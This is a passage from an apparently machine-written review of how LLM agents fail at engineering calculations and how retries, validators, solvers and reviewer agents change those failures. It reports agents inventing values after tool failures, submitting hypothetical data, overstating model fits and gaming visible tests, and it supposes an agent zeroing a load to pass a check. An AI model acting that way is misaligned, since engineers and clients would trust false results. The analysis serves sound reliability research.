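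*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that after a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated that the call had failed. This suggests that, for an engineering tool, an empty or partial result without an error message is more dangerous than a crash.

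Agents can also hide their own failures. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a model that could not get its code to work and submitted hypothetical data as its final answer.

These studies tested general tool use, so the rates may differ for engineering calculations. But in Ajenifujah and colleagues' welding study, o4-mini also gave an answer after the software had rejected its made-up inputs.

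When a tool call fails and the agent fills the gap with an invented value, the final output can still be well formed, so it does not raise the invalid-output rate. Such an agent could even have a lower rate than one that reports the gap. A low rate is therefore reassuring only if the firm also knows how often the agent's tool calls fail and what the agent does afterwards.

#### Software or a person fills the gap

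Ordinary software can also replace a missing result. Suppose a spreadsheet holds the width of the last footing, 3.00 m, which was correct for a column with the same load but little wind. The agent returns nothing for the next column, which has a wind moment of 800 kN·m, and the spreadsheet keeps the old value. The pressure under that footing would be

(1,600/3²) × (1 + 6 × 0.5/3) ≈ 356 kPa

The soil is allowed to carry 200 kPa. A default value would cause the same problem if it was too small for the job.

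A lenient parser can turn an unfinished output into a wrong number. For example, it can read a footing width of 3.6 m from a record that was cut off partway through the half-width.

A person might also repair the output by hand. An engineer rushing to meet a deadline might finish an incomplete derivation and write 3.49 m instead of 3.79 m. The result would look like the agent's work, and a reviewer might not know that someone else had completed it.

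These three routes are plausible, but they are supported by argument rather than measurements of how often they cause harm. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, gives some indirect support. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, cites four decades of such research and reports that the bias is stronger when checking takes more effort. This makes people less likely to catch a wrong number once it is in a spreadsheet or record.

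#### Someone needs the result at once

A missing calculation can usually wait in a design office, but not when a protective action depends on it. Suppose an agent reads the sensors on a bridge during a storm and calculates whether the bridge should close. If the bridge needs to close but stays open because the agent returns nothing, that is a dangerous failure under IEC 61508, even if an operator sees the error message. If 5 percent of the agent's outputs are invalid when the bridge needs to close, the probability of a dangerous failure is at least 5 percent.

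The bridge's operators can change this by closing it whenever the agent gives no answer. An invalid output is then a safe failure, although frequent false closures would be costly and might lead people to override the rule. This example is also an argument, but it follows directly from the standard's definition of a dangerous failure. For this kind of use, the invalid-output rate directly measures safety.

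#### Invalid outputs use up reviewers' time

A high invalid-output rate could also weaken the review of the remaining answers. Suppose a team has 250 hours to review 1,000 results, or 15 minutes each. If 50 invalid outputs take four hours each to redo, only 50 hours are left for the other 950 results, or about three minutes each. Reviewers would probably catch fewer silent errors in three minutes than in 15. This is also an argument rather than a finding, and a firm can avoid the problem by setting aside separate hours for redoing invalid outputs and reviewing the other results.

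#### Invalid outputs as a sign of other errors

An agent that often fails to answer might also be more likely to get its other answers wrong. If so, the invalid-output rate would be a useful warning even when the invalid outputs themselves do no harm.

Comparisons between models give little support for a link between invalid outputs and inaccuracy. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model but gave no usable answer to 5 percent of the problems. MiniMax-M2.5 answered 97.1 percent but was within 10 percent of the reference on only 5 percent. GLM-5.3, despite its many empty replies, had the highest score on readable replies in EngTrace.

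Results from newer models on harder design work also suggest that producing few invalid outputs does not guarantee good ones. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of model and agent program on 16 open-ended tasks, most of them designs for optical devices with interacting optical, electrical and thermal effects. It counted designs as invalid if they did not run or broke a required limit, such as a rule on geometry or temperature. This definition is broader than the one used so far, because it includes readable designs that break the rules.

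The number of valid designs was a poor predictor of how many met the performance targets. Combinations produced between 2 and 16 valid designs, but each met the targets on only one or two tasks. GPT-6 Astra produced 16 valid designs, 14 of which missed the targets. Most combinations attempted each task only once, so small differences between them mean little.

Invalid outputs could still help identify problems that a particular agent is more likely to get wrong. To test this, one could take problems on which some of an agent's runs were invalid and check whether its other runs were wrong more often than usual. The EngTrace results are partial evidence against the idea. Most of GLM-5.3's empty replies were on the Advanced problems, but its readable answers to those problems were about as accurate as its answers to the easy ones. However, those replies were empty because of the length limit,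 and the result might differ for an agent that stops because it cannot find a suitable method.

A sudden rise in the rate of invalid outputs may be a more useful warning than the rate itself. If an agent normally returns invalid outputs in 1 percent of runs and that rises to 6 percent, the model, the parser or the type of work may have changed, and earlier tests of its accuracy may no longer apply. This is also an argument rather than a tested result, but the rate is easy to monitor because it can be measured without knowing the right answers.

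### Who answers for the result

Professional rules hold the engineer responsible, whichever way the agent fails. According to Samsami, the model licensing law of the US National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying requires an engineer in "responsible charge" to have full professional knowledge and control of the work, including the ability to answer questions about the decisions made. The model law doesn't mention AI, but the American Society of Civil Engineers states in Policy Statement 573 that AI cannot replace the professional judgement of a licensed engineer.

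Under these rules, an engineer could not defend the 2.83 m footing by saying the agent produced it. Even the right width could be a problem if the engineer could not explain the method. An invalid output carries less professional risk at first, because there is no result to approve, but the engineer is also responsible for whatever replaces it.

Other bodies regulate how firms use the software. Since March 2026, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has required its members and regulated firms to keep registers of AI risks. Most of the extra obligations that the European Union's AI Act places on high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or later. Samsami reads the Act's list of critical infrastructure as leaving out buildings, bridges and tunnels, and as covering operation but not design or inspection. An agent that sizes footings would therefore probably fall outside the critical-infrastructure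 part of the high-risk category.

Both the American and European rules rely on a person to oversee the software, and Samsami argues that this works only if firms state how much output their reviewers can handle. A firm that used agent B would have to show that its reviewers had enough hours to check 1,000 results. It would also need to know what share of silent errors they catch, which it could estimate by planting known errors among the results. Without that estimate, it could not tell whether three or 15 wrong designs were getting through.

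## What checks, retries and repairs do to each measure

A firm worried about bad results can change the agent as well as the review. It might rerun failed problems, have a program check each answer, use a solver for the arithmetic, add a second agent as a reviewer, or let the agent stop and ask a question. Most of these changes improve one measure but can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

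### Retrying after an invalid output

The simplest remedy is to run a problem again when the parser finds no answer. Suppose each attempt is invalid with probability q and the attempts are independent. After r retries, a problem is still unanswered only if all r + 1 attempts failed, which has a probability of

q^(r+1)

GLM-5.3 gave no readable answer to 4.4 percent of the EngTrace problems. If its attempts were independent, one retry would reduce that to 0.19 percent and two to 0.0085 percent, about one problem in 12,000.

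Real retries would probably achieve much less, because all the empty replies had reached the token limit. A problem that always needs more tokens than the limit allows will fail on every attempt.

As with stable success, the effect of retries depends on how the failures are spread across the problems. If 5 percent of problems fail 88 percent of the time and the rest never fail, the average failure rate is still 4.4 percent, but two retries reduce it only to 3.4 percent. The problems that keep failing need a higher limit.

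At a temperature of zero, the model chooses the most likely token at each step, so repeating the same request will usually produce the same reply. Jeon and colleagues used that setting in their structural reliability system, but their software asked the model to correct any reply that did not fit the schema. It asked up to two more times and used the first valid reply. All 20 test problems produced a readable result, but the researchers do not say how many replies needed correcting.

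The rate of invalid outputs on the first attempt is worth reporting because retries can hide a sudden rise in it. If it rises from 1 to 6 percent, the share of outputs still invalid after two independent retries rises only from 0.0001 to 0.02 percent, which few teams would notice.

#### How a retry can create a silent error

A retry gives the agent another chance to be right, but also another chance to be wrong. Let w be the probability that an attempt gives a readable but wrong answer. With up to r independent retries after invalid outputs, the probability of ending with a wrong answer is

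w × (1 − q^(r+1)) / (1 − q)

Suppose an agent's attempts are 60 percent correct, 10 percent wrong and 30 percent invalid. The table shows how two retries change the results for 1,000 problems.

| Result | No retries | Up to two retries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 834 |
| Wrong | 100 | 139 |
| Invalid | 300 | 27 |

Overall accuracy rises from 60 to 83 percent, and valid-only accuracy stays at 86 percent. But there are 39 more wrong answers, and a reviewer has to find them among results that all look finished. If the invalid outputs come mainly from hard problems, more than 14 percent of the extra answers will be wrong.

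The effect is worse when the first reply was invalid for a good reason. The footing problem as originally worded does not say whether the allowable pressure includes the safety factor. Suppose an agent asks about this in 90 percent of runs and silently makes an assumption in the other 10 percent. A program that treats the question as an invalid output and retries up to twice will get a guessed width 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³). Constrained decoding can have a similar effect because it forces the agent to put a number in the field. It is safer to retry only when a new attempt could fix the problem, such as after a dropped connection, and to send the agent's questions to a person.

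### Validators and repair loops

A validator is a program that tests an output against fixed rules. In a repair loop, it returns a list of faults to the agent, which revises its work and resubmits it. Unlike a plain retry, this gives the agent new information. For the 2.83 m footing, a validator could report that the soil pressure is 412 kPa and the limit is 200 kPa, which would show that the footing needs to be wider. A validator that checks only the schema would report no faults, because "2.83 m" is a well-formed width.

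#### Structural designs checked against code limits

In an August 2026 study, Luo and colleagues built a repair loop for beams, trusses and frames. Five agents running on DeepSeek V4 handle the design, analysis, evaluation, drawings and report. A conventional program analyses each design and compares it with limits on deflection, stress and other quantities. If the design breaks a limit, the program sends the agent the name of the limit, the amount by which the design exceeds it, and the direction in which to change the design. The agent has up to ten rounds to fix it. A second loop then tries to improve designs that pass but score poorly on qualities such as economy.

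A single prompt, one agent with tools, and the same five agents without the loops each met the limits in 56.8 percent of runs, so adding tools and agents made no difference by itself. With the loops, the five agents met the limits in 98.6 percent of runs.

| Structure | Runs within the limits, no loops | With both loops |
|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beam | 100% | 100% |
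| Continuous beam | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 0% | 93.3% |

The size of the gain depends on the mix of cases. The researchers classify 23 of the 44 cases as starting with undersized members, so a set with better starting designs would show less improvement.

Six of the 90 frame runs still failed after ten rounds because the fault was in the arrangement of the frame, and the loop could change only the sizes of its members. As with the token limit, further attempts could not remove the cause. The system did report these designs as failures and list the limits they broke.

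As compliance rose, the designs' average minimum safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7, and they used 5.8 percent less material. Luo and colleagues see this as trimming excess, which is reasonable if the checks cover everything that matters. But spare strength also protects a structure against mistakes the checks miss, such as an underestimated load.

The 98.6 percent comes from the same checks that guided the repairs. These checks can show that a beam is strong enough for the load in the agent's model, but not that the client asked for that load. To catch misread requests, the system shows the user a preview of the structure and its loads before the analysis. In the experiments, a script gave default answers in place of the user, so the results do not show how many misreadings a user would catch.

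The compliance rate also leaves out Qwen-Max, which the researchers could not test because their software did not parse the format of its tool calls. A firm that tried to use Qwen-Max with this system would get invalid outputs that the published rate does not count.

#### Simulations that run but do not match the request

*Reliability by Architecture*, a November 2026 study on simulating underground carbon dioxide storage, measured how often an agent's input files fit the schema and how often they led to an acceptable simulation. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates flow and deformation in rock. The researchers accepted a simulation only if it ran to the end, passed checks on its physics and matched the request. They added help in stages and ran 20 attempts at each stage, split between two problems.

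| Help given | Files that fit the schema | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Documentation, examples and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Also automatic corrections to the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Also starting conditions and well settings calculated by ordinary code | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The documentation and examples raised conformance from 25 to 100 percent without producing one acceptable simulation. At the third stage, all ten files for one problem had the wrong starting pressure and temperature. For the other problem, nine of the ten files had the wrong well pressures, and the tenth stopped at a pressure check. The corrections to structure mattered once the calculated values were in place, although the table shows no benefit from them. In a separate comparison, leaving them out cut accepted simulations from 20 to 9.

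The researchers had used the same two problems while developing their rules as in the final test, so the final 20 out of 20 is not an estimate of success on new problems.

A repair can also remove the calculation along with the error. During development, an agent rewrote a whole input file to remove some warnings and deleted the event that made the solver run, so the program finished without simulating anything. The researchers then built a stricter repair process for existing files, which allows one small edit at a time and checks that the rest of the file still contains the required parts. It fixed all three faults they planted, each with a single edit, but they had chosen faults that the process was designed to handle.

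Some errors passed the physics checks. One request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for four years and then monitor the site for six, but the files set the rate at 5 or 10 kg per second, with no end to the injection. The simulated rock gained exactly as much carbon dioxide as the wells put in, so the check on conservation of mass passed. At 10 kg per second for the full ten years, the total would be 12.5 times the amount requested. The researchers added a comparison between the file and the request, and the next five runs passed it.

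In another test, they switched off the input checks and planted seven faults. Five made the program stop or fail a physics check. The other two, a negative rock density and a sealing layer as permeable as the storage layer, produced results that passed. The full system rejects a negative density before it runs the simulation. The permeability is harder to check because the value is normal for rock and wrong only for that layer. One input check covers permeability, but it passes if at least one value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one.

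### Giving the agent a limit to meet

An agent can also check its own work if it knows how accurate the result has to be. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) asked agents to build simulation models of five devices in Modelica, a language for describing physical systems. Each agent received a description and measurements. For four of the devices, the researchers had simulated the measurements and added random noise, and the task stated the size of the noise.

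An agent could therefore check its model with one division:

r = RMSE / σ

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical distance between the model's output and the measurements, and σ is the typical size of the noise. Their ratio, r = RMSE/σ, is about 1 for a perfect model, because the measurements still contain noise. If the model has a typical error b of its own, the expected squared distance is σ² + b². The researchers accepted values of r up to √2, where the model's own error is as large as the noise.

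Of 138 graded runs by nine language models, 80 succeeded. In 39 of the 58 failures, the agent delivered a model whose error exceeded the limit even on the data used to fit it. The median r for these was 3.6, so the typical model error was about 3.5 times the noise. In 23 cases, the agent reported the excess error or a limitation of the model but delivered it anyway. In 10, the agent described the fit as close to the noise, although its own figures showed otherwise.

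The original task did not state the limit. In a follow-up, Frochte and Schmidt repeated three of the combinations that had failed most often, with and without the limit stated. In some runs, they also told the agent to compare its results with the limit, repair any model that exceeded it, and report the violation if it delivered such a model anyway.

| Model and device | Original task | Limit stated | Limit and instructions |
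|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, mass on a spring | 0 of 3 solved | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, sled on a spring | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8, sled on a spring | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Of the 24 runs with a stated limit, 13 succeeded, compared with none of the nine without it. On the sled, six of Claude Sonnet 5's runs still exceeded the limit on their own data, but Sonnet disclosed this in all six reports. Numerical accuracy had hardly changed, but a client could now see errors they might have missed.

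The agents could tell from the limit that something was wrong, but not what it was. In many of the failed runs, they had joined the recorded input values with straight lines, which turned sudden changes in force into gradual ones. Every successful run in the follow-up used a different method.

A model can also fit its data closely and be physically impossible. Qwen3.8 modeled a battery-powered motor, and the model's error was at most 1.03 times the noise on every experiment the agent received. But the simulated motor drew 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy. In a motor of this type, the same constant links voltage to speed and torque to current, but the agent had fitted two different values. Errors in the battery voltage, resistance and inductance compensated for the mismatch, so more measurements of the same kind would not have revealed it.

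Comparing the power going in with the power coming out reveals the fault. Frochte and Schmidt added this check after seeing the model, and of the 68 models they could apply it to, only this one failed. The model also broke a rule about permitted components, but they point out that a version with a permitted battery would have passed everything except the power check.

Another report listed almost perfect parameter values, but the delivered file still contained the starting guesses, and its error was 750 times the noise. A validator therefore has to test the file rather than the agent's report.

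### Handing the arithmetic to a solver

A solver removes many of the errors a language model makes when it calculates in text. Jeon and colleagues gave 20 reliability problems to their system, which writes code for tested solvers, and to Gemma 4 26B, which answered directly. The median error in the probability of failure was 3.8 percent with the solvers and 76.6 percent without. Both approaches gave a readable number for every problem, so the invalid-output rate would not have shown this difference in accuracy.

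The solver cannot detect a wrong choice of method by the agent. For one bridge girder, the agent picked a method that treats the boundary between safe and failed conditions as straight, although here it was strongly curved. The solver ran without an error and gave a failure probability of about 0.12 percent. The reference value was 2.3 percent, about 19 times as high, and Gemma's direct answer was closer to it. The system offers the user a more accurate second calculation after this method, but the test did not use it. In a separate test, the agent that chooses methods picked the reference category for 13 of the 20 problems.

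*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested a similar division of work at GKN Aerospace, which makes parts for jet engines. Each time the engine's manufacturer sends new loads, the company has to check the strength of a structure at the rear of the engine. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 read the company's written procedure and the new data, then wrote code that called the company's tools, which did the calculations.

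The new data differed from the previous delivery in four ways. The file format and the names of some points on the structure had changed, which would make a conventional script fail visibly. The units had changed from metric to imperial, and the manufacturer had asked for all forces in one direction to be multiplied by 1.04. A script could miss either of these changes without giving a warning. If it read pounds of force as newtons, the loads would be 4.4 times too small. If it left out the factor, the affected forces would be 3.8 percent too small, an error that would pass a benchmark with a 5 percent tolerance.

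The agent handled all four changes correctly in ten out of ten runs. Ten successes in a row show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the success rate on this task is at least 74 percent. According to the researchers' table, it would take 29 successes in a row to show a rate of at least 90 percent. Before the final test, the researchers had revised the documents and the setup and moved to larger models. They did not test how the agent handles company documents that contradict each other.

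A second language model judged the ten runs and agreed with the human expert that all ten were correct. Because the expert found no incorrect runs, this agreement doesn't show whether the model can detect them.

### A second agent as reviewer

A reviewing agent can look for errors that no one has written a rule for. *Reliability by Architecture* tested one on 12 pairs of input files. One file in each pair was valid, and the other contradicted a requirement that the existing checks did not cover. The reviewer found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the 12 valid files and sent the other 11 to a person.

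If most files were valid, the reviewer's false alarms would create a lot of unnecessary work. In the test, it flagged 11 of the 12 valid files. If 50 files in 1,000 were defective and it performed the same way, it would flag all 50 and about 871 of the 950 valid ones, so only about one flagged file in 18 would have a real fault. This estimate is rough because it rests on 12 valid files. The reviewer also corrected defective files, and 7 of its 12 corrections passed the existing checks, although one of them also changed an unrelated setting. The researchers had required it to approve at least 11 of the 12 valid files, so they left it out of their main system.

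Reviews by coding agents have the opposite weakness. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten agents on software projects. On average, the agents completed 95 percent of requests given one at a time, but 51 percent when each request built on the last. They reported a request as done once their own tests passed, even if those tests missed a mistake. They could not catch such mistakes by reviewing the code. An outside check improved the results. The simulation reviewer may have had an easier task, because each planted fault contradicted something written in the request.

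A second agent can also make people less careful. During development, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues noticed that they were more tempted to accept a result once a reviewing agent had approved it, and that they read its conclusion before examining the work. In an invented example, an engineer working alone catches 80 percent of 40 silent errors and misses 8. If a reviewing agent first catches half of the 40, but the engineer relaxes and catches only half of the rest, 10 get through. A team should therefore measure the agent and the engineer together.

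### Permission to stop and ask

An agent that is allowed to stop will produce more invalid outputs and, if it stops for good reasons, fewer silent errors. In the main test of the aerospace study, the agent was free to adapt to the four changes in the data, and it gave correct results in all ten runs. The researchers then told it to stop if the data did not match the written procedure. Given the same four changes, it identified all of them and stopped before calling the load-processing tool, again in all ten runs. The new instruction raised the invalid-output rate from 0 to 100 percent, if a run counts as invalid when it does not return the requested loads, even though the agent followed its instructions in both tests.

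A team should report an agent's deliberate stops separately from crashes and empty replies. It also needs to know whether each stop was necessary, which it can test by giving the agent two versions of the same problem, one complete and one with a value missing. A good agent solves the complete version and asks for the missing value in the other.

Luo and colleagues tested their system on 33 requests that were vague, contradictory, incomplete, irrelevant or otherwise awkward. It failed three at first, because it asked too many rounds of questions or misunderstood a cancellation. After they fixed those faults, it passed all 33. The retest used the same requests, so it confirms the fixes but is weaker evidence of how the system would handle new ones.

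### When an agent is tuned to the check

An agent may treat any check it can see as its target. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents that had access to the tests for a software library. They passed the tests by building the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, while the library itself was missing or unused.

The same could happen with the footing. Suppose a validator that takes the loads from the agent's own record rejects the 2.83 m width because the soil pressure is too high. The agent could widen the footing, or it could set the wind moment to zero. With no moment, the calculated pressure would be 1,600/2.83², or 199.8 kPa, and the undersized footing would pass. A validator that takes the loads from the client's request would still reject it.

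The second loop in Luo and colleagues' system chooses designs by a quality score that the researchers also use to measure the results, so a higher score is weak evidence of a better design. The researchers acknowledge this and also report safety factors and material use. When they removed the loop in a smaller test, the average score fell from 72.4 to 67.5, but every design still met the limits.

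One safeguard is to keep some tests hidden from the agent. Frochte and Schmidt ran the 80 successful models on five experiments that no agent had seen, and 72 passed. The other eight had errors in quantities that the original measurements had barely tested, such as the difference between static and sliding friction. But hidden tests of the same kind as the original ones can miss the same errors, and the motor model that created energy passed all five.
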